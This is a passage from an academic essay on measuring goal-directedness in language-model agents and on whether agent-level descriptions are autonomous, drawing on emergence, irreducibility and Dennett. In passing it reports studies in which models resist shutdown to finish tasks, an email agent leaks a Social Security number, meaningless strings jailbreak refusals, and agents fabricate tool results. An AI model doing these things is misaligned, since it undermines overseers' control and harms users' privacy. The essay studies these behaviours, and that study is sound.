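When an observer has attributed the wrong goal to a system, as with the coin, they can correct the forecast by attributing a different goal, and the system still looks like an agent. The same is true when the observer has left out a belief and adds it. After either correction, the observer can also predict what the system will do in new cases.

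Overestimating an agent's ability does a little more damage to predictions. An observer can still correctly predict that the agent will try, but not that it will succeed. Shapira and colleagues put their email agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, which means the agents can carry out well-defined subtasks but can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. An observer who knows this should expect them to sometimes continue when a competent assistant would ask the owner. But predicting exactly which sums or spellings a model will get wrong usually requires facts about tokens and training.

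If the system has switched to a different character, an observer can still predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with the new character's goals instead of the old one's. The new goals don't explain why the switch happened, because neither character chose it.

Inputs that affect a model regardless of their meaning are the clearest exception. While a meaningless string is affecting the model, the model's goals and beliefs don't predict its answer. They may still predict its answers to every ordinary input, but an observer can't rely on them without knowing which inputs are ordinary.

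Variance alone does not invalidate a description of the agent's average behaviour, but it limits what anyone can say about a single run. The answers about disconnection came from Claude Sonnet 4, in an example from Hägele and colleagues, who note that running a model again often fixes such failures. Running it again would not fix a wrong goal, so repetition is an easy first test for distinguishing the two.

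### Cases that fit two kinds

Several of the cases belong under two headings. The email agent had a false belief about where the message was and lacked a tool for deleting messages. In the shutdown test, Google DeepMind had to correct both the goal and a belief about priorities. When a request for a Python string brings out a hostile character, the model is acting as a different character, and the input has triggered the change regardless of its meaning. The models fine-tuned on insecure code contradicted themselves so often that their hostility may be partly a new character and partly random variation. The model in the hacking exercise may have believed that its targets were simulated, or may have cared more about winning than about whether they were.

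Shapira and colleagues describe another agent, Jarvis, whose failure is hard to classify. It refused when someone asked for the Social Security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number. Perhaps Jarvis didn't notice that the email contained private details, in which case the observer failed to account for what Jarvis believed. Or perhaps its trained refusal is triggered by the words "Social Security number" in a request and not by what the reply will reveal. One could test the first explanation by asking Jarvis to list the private details in the email before it answers. If it lists the number and still sends the whole email, that explanation is wrong.

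A failure can have two causes, so overlap between categories doesn't by itself discredit the sorting. A bigger problem is that a wrong goal and a missing belief can produce exactly the same behaviour, as in the shutdown tests. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair. To sort such cases, researchers have to change what the agent believes and see how it behaves, or look inside the model.

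### A goal for every behaviour

A more basic objection to the sorting is that any behaviour fits some goal if the goal may be odd enough. One could say that the model that called 9.11 larger than 9.8 wanted to give that answer in question-and-answer format and to tell the truth in the plainer format. If observers may attribute goals like these, every failure becomes a case of attributing the wrong goal, and none are left for the other five kinds.

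*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to limit this. It starts from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. It defines a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising that goal.

To turn this into a number, they need to know what the hypothesis predicts. They don't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they consider agents at every level of competence and, at each level, assume as little else as possible about how the agent behaves. For a single choice among $n$ options, this gives

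$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}, \qquad \mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \log \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the choice and $U$ is the utility that represents the goal. The number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow utility. At $\beta = 0$ the predicted agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The first term of the score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting $\beta$ gives to the system's actual choices, and the second is the log-probability under random guessing. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

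Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, each half the time. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and that getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting $\beta$ is $\log 2$, because $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$ is then $2/(2+0.5)$, or 0.8. The average log-probability is

$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50,$$

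while guessing gives $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the most that one choice between two options allows, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who objects.)

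Odd goals are still a problem, because if goals may be about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the observer choose in advance which facts the goal may be about, and leave out the actions themselves. They remark that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. If the goal has to be about something beyond the text, such as whether the user ends up with the right answer, it can't be the odd goal of calling 9.11 larger in one format. MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

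The result then depends heavily on which facts the observer chooses. If the observer leaves out the facts that the system's goal concerns, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and treat the score as a measure of how much evidence a particular set of facts provides.

They also prove a theorem that bears on resistance to shutdown. If an agent's choices affect its final aim only through an intermediate step, and nothing else connects the choices to the aim, the agent scores at least as high for the step as for the aim. Suppose blocking a shutdown helps an agent finish its task only by keeping it running. Its score for "wants to finish" then can't exceed its score for "wants to keep running", however many runs the observer watches. The observer can tell the two goals apart only if someone changes the situation, as Google DeepMind did by moving the shutdown.

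### Objections to the measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are easier to answer than others.

One problem concerns goals that the agent can't reach or influence. If there is no cheese for a mouse to find, no strategy is better than any other, so wandering at random looks just like seeking cheese. MacDermott and colleagues address this by proving that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that such problems could easily be fixed, and that the proof may cover their example of a stone that craves cheese. But they reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get when there is no cheese, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That seems right, but it matters little for forecasting,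 because a score of 0 still means that the goal won't help to predict what this mouse does.

A more troublesome gap is that the measure can make a false belief look like a different goal. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but believes the cheese is always on the right, and so always goes right. It finds the cheese half the time and scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as a mouse that tosses a coin, but it scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. Anyone who relied on the score would replace the mouse's goal instead of correcting its belief. The measure compares choices with the actual surroundings, so it works best for agents that see those surroundings correctly.

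It can also confuse lack of ability with lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $R$ is an average result. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a tool that measures a block's height with some random error. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its score is then two-thirds, and the missing third is effort that it could have made.

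Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's skill by testing the parts of a task separately. All eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to reach its full ability. Someone who saw only the towers might have concluded that the models were bad at measuring.

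Rajcic and Søgaard agree that this approach could in theory deal with the stone. But it tests only goals given in the prompt, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. The experiments also date from March and April 2025 and mostly used models released before 2025. They left out reasoning models, which tended to make up the results of their own actions. Newer agents may well make fuller use of their abilities.

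Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about grain is harder to answer. For every goal, there is a slightly more specific one that fits the same behaviour. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or to keep for later. The same problem arose when MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid to reach a goal region, which they widened from one square to four. As the region widened, the agent scored lower for the goal they had given it, because it was easier to succeed by luck. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

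Beliefs have the same problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of someone who arrives at work and says that they left their keycard at home. Different answers to whether they believe it is in the bedroom may give the same predictions in every situation anyone cares about, and there may be no fact about which is correct. This hardly matters in everyday forecasting, because goals that differ only in untested situations give the same forecast in tested ones. It matters in new situations, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone measured the system. They suggest that changing the environment could help separate real goals from ones that merely happened to fit the behavior, but leave this to future work.

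They have no answer yet to the objection about other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that wants the same cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If the second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram becomes circular, and the simple calculation no longer applies. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can avoid this by treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, but then gets the wrong answer whenever the agents respond to one another. MacDermott and colleagues already expected that the calculation might be too demanding even for a single agent in a complicated environment.

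Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They recommend watching agents interact in realistic simulations instead. Their conclusion seems correct but less damaging than their title suggests. Once someone has fixed which facts a goal may be about, the observer can no longer choose whether the mouse scores 0.69 or 0. The six kinds of failure are principled in the same limited way, because an observer who has ruled out goals tailored to fit the behaviour can be wrong about which kind a failure belongs to. This leaves open whether a description that only fits a system can also be autonomous.

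### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

When several goals and beliefs fit a model's behaviour, its activations might narrow them down, though Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this too. Systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. But raw weights are hard to interpret, and a network's activations during a task may be easier.

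Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried both approaches on one agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time toward a goal square. They used 300 grids, from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floor to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each.

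The agent chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent was responding to the goal's location. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer could attribute this behavior to a second goal or to a habit left over from training, so it is another failure that fits two kinds.

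Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. Roughly 70% of the squares in the reconstructed maps were correct. The maps showed walls only vaguely, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers treated each map as the model's beliefs about the grid and worked out the best moves for an agent with those beliefs.

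The two kinds of evidence broadly agreed. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones according to the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been sensible actions based on a false belief. The score for the mistaken mouse does not distinguish between the two.

The agreement has limits. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were the best ones on the real grid, so an observer who could see the grid would predict the model slightly better by ignoring its supposed beliefs. The maps did better than the real grid when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also gives any move more chances to count as correct. The maps also leave about 42% of the mistakes unexplained, rising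 to 63% in the densest mazes.

It is also uncertain whether the model uses these maps. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer, at the kind of token from which they had read the maps, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the one just before the move. The activations they read may therefore contain the information in the maps without guiding the model's moves. The maps also had no category for keys, so we can't tell from the internal evidence whether the model wanted the useless key or was only drawn to it by habit.

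## Whether the difficulty of predicting from the mechanism makes agent descriptions autonomous

Researchers who have all of a model's weights still mostly find out what it will do by running it. One argument for the autonomy of agent descriptions starts from this difficulty:

1. Nobody can feasibly predict a model's behaviour from its weights except by running the model.
2. Goal-level descriptions do predict its behaviour.
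3. Goal-level descriptions therefore form a level of their own and are not just a summary of the mechanism.

Failed predictions cast doubt on step 2, but step 1 would be weak even if goal-level predictions never failed. Step 1 is true if it means that predicting from the weights takes too much work for anyone to do today, but that is a fact about present-day observers and their computers. To support step 3, step 1 would have to mean that no observer could ever predict from the weights, which is much harder to show.

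### Processes with no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate roughly where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position for every day in between, because a formula gives its position on any date. Wolfram (2002) argued in *A New Kind of Science* that many processes have no such shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome without doing almost as much computation as the process itself.

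Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates all the cells at once, setting each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and the rule gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. Some quickly produce a uniform or repeating row. Others produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram conjectured from experiments that most of these are irreducible.

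Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, built a theory of emergence on this idea. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale facts but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by working through the small-scale interactions step by step. Bedau's best-known example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly for 1,103 steps and then settles down. According to Bedau, even a calculator of almost unlimited speed could calculate this only by going through the steps.

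Bedau counts only some weakly emergent phenomena as autonomous in an interesting sense. Suppose a jumble of cells in the Game of Life happens to send out six gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. Six more gliders come from a glider gun, an arrangement of cells that always produces them at regular intervals. Simulation is the only way to derive either stream. But only the second has a large-scale explanation, because many different arrangements of cells are glider guns, and any gun of the same type would have produced the same stream. Bedau calls the autonomy of the accidental stream merely epistemological, because it reflects only how hard the stream is to explain, while the gun belongs to an objective large-scale structure.

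The gun is special because the same large-scale fact holds across many different small-scale arrangements. The difficulty of derivation can't be what sets it apart, since both streams are equally hard to derive.

### What irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that irreducibility rules out much less than Bedau's argument needs. Wolfram did not define irreducibility precisely, so Tabatabaei Ghomi tries several definitions and finds that each still allows useful predictions.

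One definition relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in all cases. But the proof allows for many separate methods that each work for a broad class of cases.

Under another definition, a process is irreducible if no method of predicting it takes work that grows more slowly than the process's own. For example, suppose one bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation. Counting them by adding one for each division takes $2^n-1$ additions over $n$ generations, while doubling the total each generation takes only $n$ steps. Growth rates, however, determine which method is faster only in the long run, so a method with a worse growth rate can still be faster than the process for as long as anyone cares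 about. A third definition covers problems that would take impossibly long to solve exactly, such as finding the shortest route through a hundred towns, but people often find good approximate solutions to these quickly.

Irreducibility therefore rules out prediction only for all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. No forecast in science meets those standards, and forecasters don't grade one another by them. Weather forecasters often use the Brier score,

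$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-E_{ij})^2,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability a forecaster gave to outcome $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, it rains on all ten days and two forecasters both get six of them right. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66. Both forecasters fall short of perfection, but they are not equally bad.

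This creates a dilemma for Bedau. If "predict" means "predict perfectly", irreducible systems are unpredictable, but so is every other physical system, and emergence no longer distinguishes some systems from others. If good but imperfect predictions count, irreducibility doesn't rule them out. Bedau has suggested that emergence comes in degrees, but irreducibility provides no way to measure them. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure them by the amount of simulation a derivation needs, and found that the amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step.

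The argument about language models has the same problem, because "predict" has to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If it means getting every token right on every input, step 1 is probably true, but step 2 is false, since predictions from goals don't specify every token. If it means usually being right about what the agent will try to do, step 2 is much more plausible. But then step 1 requires that nobody can make even these rougher predictions from the mechanism, and researchers already make some. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before a reply indicate whether a model is about to refuse. They had to run the model on the request, but didn't need it to write the reply.

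### Why the large-scale behaviour must have a pattern

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's definition includes too much. A grid of random-looking cells may also be impossible to derive except by simulation, but it has no large-scale pattern to explain. Berenstain therefore adds the requirement that the large-scale state be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell. A row of a million 1s is highly compressible, while a typical row of a million coin tosses is not.

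Berenstain also draws on the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who require that a real pattern hold in cases nobody has observed. Many curves fit the past prices of a share, but an analyst wants one that will also fit next month's. Repairs to failed goal-level predictions must likewise hold in new cases.

The amendment excludes randomness but not much else, since any amount of compression satisfies it. English text is compressible because spelling and grammar are regular, so a language model's output would qualify even if the model had no goals. To support step 3, the goals would have to add to the compression by making the model's choices more predictable than they would be from grammar and habit alone. That requirement is a version of step 2, so Berenstain's condition makes the argument depend more on step 2, which failed predictions call into question. Berenstain also keeps Bedau's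 condition about simulation, so Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection still applies.

### A rule with no exceptions

A cellular automaton can look random cell by cell and still follow a simple rule at a larger scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for such rules by coarse-graining, that is, replacing each group of neighbouring cells with a single cell. In one example, coarse-graining turns rule 146, which produces complex, random-looking patterns, into the far simpler rule 128.

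| Cell and its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can shorten a row of cells by dividing it into groups of three and replacing each group with a single cell, which is 1 if all three cells are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the original row follows rule 146 for three steps, the shorter row follows rule 128 for one step.

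We can check this by working out how three 1s in a row can arise under rule 146. Each 1 must come from the pattern 111, 100 or 001, and the patterns of neighbouring cells overlap. If the first came from 001, the next cell's pattern would have to begin with 01, and both patterns that begin this way give 0. If the first came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third would then be 0 for the same reason. So all three must come from 111, and there must have been five 1s in a row one step earlier. By the same reasoning, there were seven 1s two steps earlier and nine 1s three steps earlier. A group therefore consists of three 1s after three steps only if that group and both its neighbours consisted of 1s at the start. The reverse also holds, because nine 1s shrink to seven, five and then three, so the groups follow rule 128.

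In symbols, let $F$ be three steps of rule 146, $G$ one step of rule 128, and $P$ the grouping. Then for every possible row $x$,

$$P(F(x)) = G(P(x)).$$

Running the detailed system and then grouping the cells gives the same result as grouping the cells and then running the simpler system. The simpler system's behavior can also be predicted without working through every step. Under rule 128, a string of 1s loses one cell at each end per step, so a string of 100 disappears after 50 steps.

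Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a coarse rule only if it had no exceptions, and they still coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that coarse rules exist for these too, but that they lacked the computing power to find them.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, but Israeli and Goldenfeld count rule 110 as irreducible because it is a universal computer. Their earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), describes a system in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who ignores the letters gets an exact and predictable rule for the digits.

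These coarse rules achieve perfect accuracy by leaving out a great deal. If rule 146 starts from random cells, one group in eight consists of three 1s. After one step of the coarse rule the figure is one in 512, and after two steps it is one in 32,768. The coarse row is soon almost entirely 0s, while complicated patterns continue in the detailed row. A coarse rule for rule 110 leaves out even more. It uses 1 for the sequence 01010 and 0 for any other group of five cells. Under rule 110, 01010 can appear only in the starting row, so the coarse rule correctly predicts only 0s from the first step on, which tells us almost nothing about the detailed row.

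Goal-level descriptions, by contrast, cover a huge range of behaviour but have exceptions. Like rule 128, they discard detail, such as the exact wording of a request. Changing a 0 to a 1 in rule 146 may alter the detailed pattern without limit, but it never affects the coarse row as long as no group in the starting row changes between 0 and 1. In a language model, however, the discarded detail sometimes affects the behaviour that the goal-level description is about. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question about 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one format and wrongly in another, and meaningless strings can turn a refusal into compliance. By Israeli and Goldenfeld's standard, one such case is enough to reject a coarse description. A weaker standard might still leave some autonomy.

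The example also shows that a level can be autonomous even when it is easy to derive from the one below. We derived rule 128 from rule 146 in a paragraph, yet anyone can use rule 128 to predict the coarse row without looking at the individual cells. The accidental stream of gliders suggests that being hard to derive is not enough to make a level autonomous.

### Running the model to see what it does

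*AI and World Models* (2026) gives an especially strong version of step 1. It argues that because nobody has a theory of how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, passing a test shows only that the network passed that test, and no set of tests could justify conclusions about the full range of uses. This goes too far, since testing a model on a large random sample of inputs lets us put a likely upper limit on how often it fails on other inputs from the same source. But the argument is right about inputs that differ from the sample, as jailbreaks often do.

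*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) applies Bedau's idea to neural networks. It hypothesizes that the only way to find out which abilities a network will learn from its training data is to train it. That may be true, but an observer who already has the trained weights faces an easier problem than predicting what training will produce.

Such an observer can run the model on a given input. Random sampling need not prevent exact prediction, because the random numbers come from a deterministic program, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) points out. An observer with the same weights, input and starting value for that program can in principle produce the model's exact reply before the user sees it. This takes a lot of computation, but no more than the agent itself uses. If the agent uses tools, the observer also needs to know what the tools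 will return, which may depend on emails that nobody has written yet.

Forecasting what the model will do across all inputs is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nobody could run them all. But a large number of inputs doesn't make a system irreducible. A calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers has about 10²⁰ inputs, and people can predict its answers because they know a short rule that covers all of them. Nobody has found a comparable rule for language models at the level of the mechanism.

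It is also hard to predict a model's reply without running the model. This is the best candidate for irreducibility, but nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. The halting problem does not settle the matter. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that a neural network on an ordinary computer, which stores numbers with limited precision, always finishes in a finite number of steps. Partial shortcuts are already in use. Companies speed up large models by having a smaller model guess the next few tokens for the large one to check, which saves time only because many of the guesses are right.

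The evidence so far therefore suggests that predicting from the mechanism takes a lot of work, though irreducibility remains possible. This matters for a debate between Berenstain and the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who objects that the difficulty of deriving something is only a fact about what people can know. Berenstain replies that a limit reflects something about the world itself if one can prove that it holds for every possible observer. That reply is reasonable where such a proof exists, but none exists for any language model.

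If the only obstacle to predicting from the mechanism is the price of computing, step 3 makes the autonomy of goals depend on that price. Suppose computing became so cheap that anyone could run any model instantly. Step 1 would be much weaker, but the models would be no less like agents. Goal-level descriptions would also still be useful, because a single run shows only what a model does with one set of instructions. The explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro wanted to finish its task also predicts when the model will accept a shutdown, and the same explanation held for two OpenAI models with entirely different weights. Like the explanation of the glider gun, it covers many different mechanisms.

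*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) likewise reserves the word "emergence" for cases in which a network performs a task well and has also formed new coarse-grained representations that go with that success, so surprising success alone is not enough. It argues that emergence matters because it greatly reduces the effort needed to describe, predict and control a system. By that standard, the difficulty of predicting a network is only a reason to look for a description that takes less effort to use.

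### Whether unpredictability is a sign of agency

Some people treat unpredictability as a sign of agency. Wolfram suggested that we credit a system with freedom mainly when we can't easily predict what it will do. Azadi (2025) goes further in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claiming to prove that any truly autonomous system must have undecidable behaviour. "Autonomous" here describes an agent that runs itself, not a level of description.

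Azadi defines a system as autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its current input, it produces some of its actions from its own internal logic, and it can both read and change its environment. Azadi then considers an autonomous system that can pursue arbitrary goals. Such a system could carry out any computation by using its environment as a notepad, so it could be given the task of running another program until that program stops. Predicting whether the system will ever finish would mean solving the halting problem, which no method can do in every case.

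The proof depends mostly on the assumption about arbitrary goals. A thermostat with a timer seems to meet the three conditions but is easy to predict. The proof also needs unlimited time and memory, which Azadi acknowledges real systems lack. Even if they had both, the proof would show only that some questions about some tasks are undecidable. The same is true of an idealised office computer, but people can still predict that it will open a spreadsheet.

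Even if the theorem is correct, it shows only that autonomy implies undecidability. Using unpredictability as evidence of agency would require the converse, which is false. The cellular automaton Rule 110 has undecidable behaviour, but there is no reason to think it is an agent. Azadi cannot consistently accept the converse either, because the same paper denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, however complex they are. A language-model agent with a file system comes about as close to the three conditions as any real machine, so the denial must rest on something other than predictability. Azadi takes the denial from the biologist Johannes Jaeger, who argues that algorithms can't produce true agency.

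Dennett's approach is the opposite of Azadi's, because it makes successful prediction the reason for attributing a goal. This is why a mouse that moves at random scores 0 for wanting cheese on the measure by MacDermott and colleagues. Both approaches can be partly right, because an agent may be predictable in one respect and not in another. Someone playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make. But only the predictable outcome is evidence that the program is trying to win, since a program that chose its moves at random would be even harder to predict.

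An answer that nobody foresaw from a jailbroken model does not show that the model has a will of its own. An observer who suspects a hidden goal can test this by stating the goal and checking whether assuming it makes the model's next answers easier to predict.

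## Whether failed predictions make agent descriptions mere approximations

Suppose that attributing a goal to a model does make its answers easier to predict. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that the goal is only a convenient summary of what the mechanism does. The argument goes as follows:

1. A meaningless string can make a model grant a request that it would otherwise refuse, and only facts about activations explain why.
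2. Facts of the same sort would also explain why the model refuses the request without the string.
3. The mechanism therefore explains both the successes and the failures of goal-level prediction, while goals explain only the successes.
4. If one description explains everything that another does and more besides, the other is just an approximate summary of it.

Step 1 of the sceptic's argument needs only one clear failure. Step 2 is hard to deny, since a model produces every reply, good or bad, by the same kind of arithmetic. Step 4 has respectable precedents. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes the philosopher Peter Smith on centres of gravity. The assumption that gravity acts between one point in the Earth and one in the Moon is strictly false, but it is good enough for many calculations. Smith noticed that Dennett wanted to claim more for beliefs, which were supposed to belong to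 a pattern that is really there.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett argues that a pattern in some data is real if describing the data through it takes less information than listing the data item by item. He illustrates this with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program printed five black bars in every picture but added a little random noise to some and a lot to others. A dot-by-dot list takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, it is much shorter to give the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. The list of exceptions gets longer as the noise increases, and for the noisiest picture the rule saves nothing. Dennett therefore counts every exception towards the length of the description, and the pattern is real if the total is still shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

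We can do the same sum for an agent. Suppose it makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to grant each of 1,000 requests. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. An observer has a rule, based on the agent's goal, that takes 100 bits to state and gets 50 of the choices wrong. The observer must also say how many errors there are and which choices they affect. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to pick 50 choices out of 1,000, so the total is

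$$100+\log_2 1001+\log_2\binom{1000}{50}\approx 100+10+282=392 \text{ bits}.$$

The goal is part of a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because using it shortens the description of the agent's behavior from 1,000 bits to 392. With about 310 errors, it would no longer shorten the description.

A hundred bits encodes only a dozen or so letters of ordinary text, so the calculation favours the goal by assuming that the reader already knows what words such as "harm" mean. It seems fair to leave this knowledge out, since the reader can reuse it for any number of agents, but a sceptic could reasonably ask to count a share of it.

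A simpler rule may also account for some of the predictive success attributed to the goal. Suppose the agent said yes 900 times out of 1,000. The rule "it always says yes" mentions no goal and takes perhaps 10 bits to state, or about 484 bits in total once its 100 errors are recorded. This rule would have saved 516 of the 608 bits that the goal-based rule saves, so only the other 92 are evidence for the goal. The same problem arose in the shutdown experiments, where "it will issue another command" might be the best forecast for models that silently carried on.

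The same count of bits applies to repairs. If a repair removes 30 of the 50 errors, the list of exceptions shrinks from 282 bits to 138, so the repair is worth adding if it takes fewer than 144 bits to state. This holds whether the repair mentions a belief or an activation. A repair that handles a single error usually takes more bits to state than it saves, which is the problem with inventing a special belief for each failure. Dennett makes a similar point about an observer who insists that someone thought a gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and who then needs another story to explain that mistake.

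Dennett answers step 4 by imagining two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the bars and expects to lose fairly often. Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate much more. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that betting on it is making him rich, perhaps richer than Brown because he can place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. He makes the same reply to Paul Churchland, a philosopher who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. A neural description would get more cases right, but few people will have reason to switch to it if it is nearly as long as the full list of the data.

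The sceptic can accept that Jones wins and still ask what explains the winnings, since being easy to use doesn't make something a cause. Dennett replies by comparing a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window with the same sign in Tokyo. How many people come in depends far more on what passers-by take the sign to mean than on its colour or typeface. If changing the meaning changes how many come in and changing the typeface does not, then we should look for the cause at the level of meaning.

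Researchers can apply this test directly to language models, and the results are mixed. Models usually give much the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. But Llama-3.1-8B's answer to whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger depended on the format of the prompt, which has no bearing on the correct answer.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The saving depends on which 1,000 choices the observer has to describe. If an adversary picks inputs on which the rule is right only half the time, the list of exceptions takes about 995 bits and the total is about 1,105, which is more than the plain list. The same weights can therefore produce choices that show the pattern on one set of inputs and not on another.

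Whether a goal is real depends on the choice of inputs, but once someone has fixed the inputs, it is an objective fact whether the goal shortens the description. Dennett's definition was about a pattern in particular data. The harder problem is that a defender could choose the inputs after seeing the results and keep only those on which the rule works.

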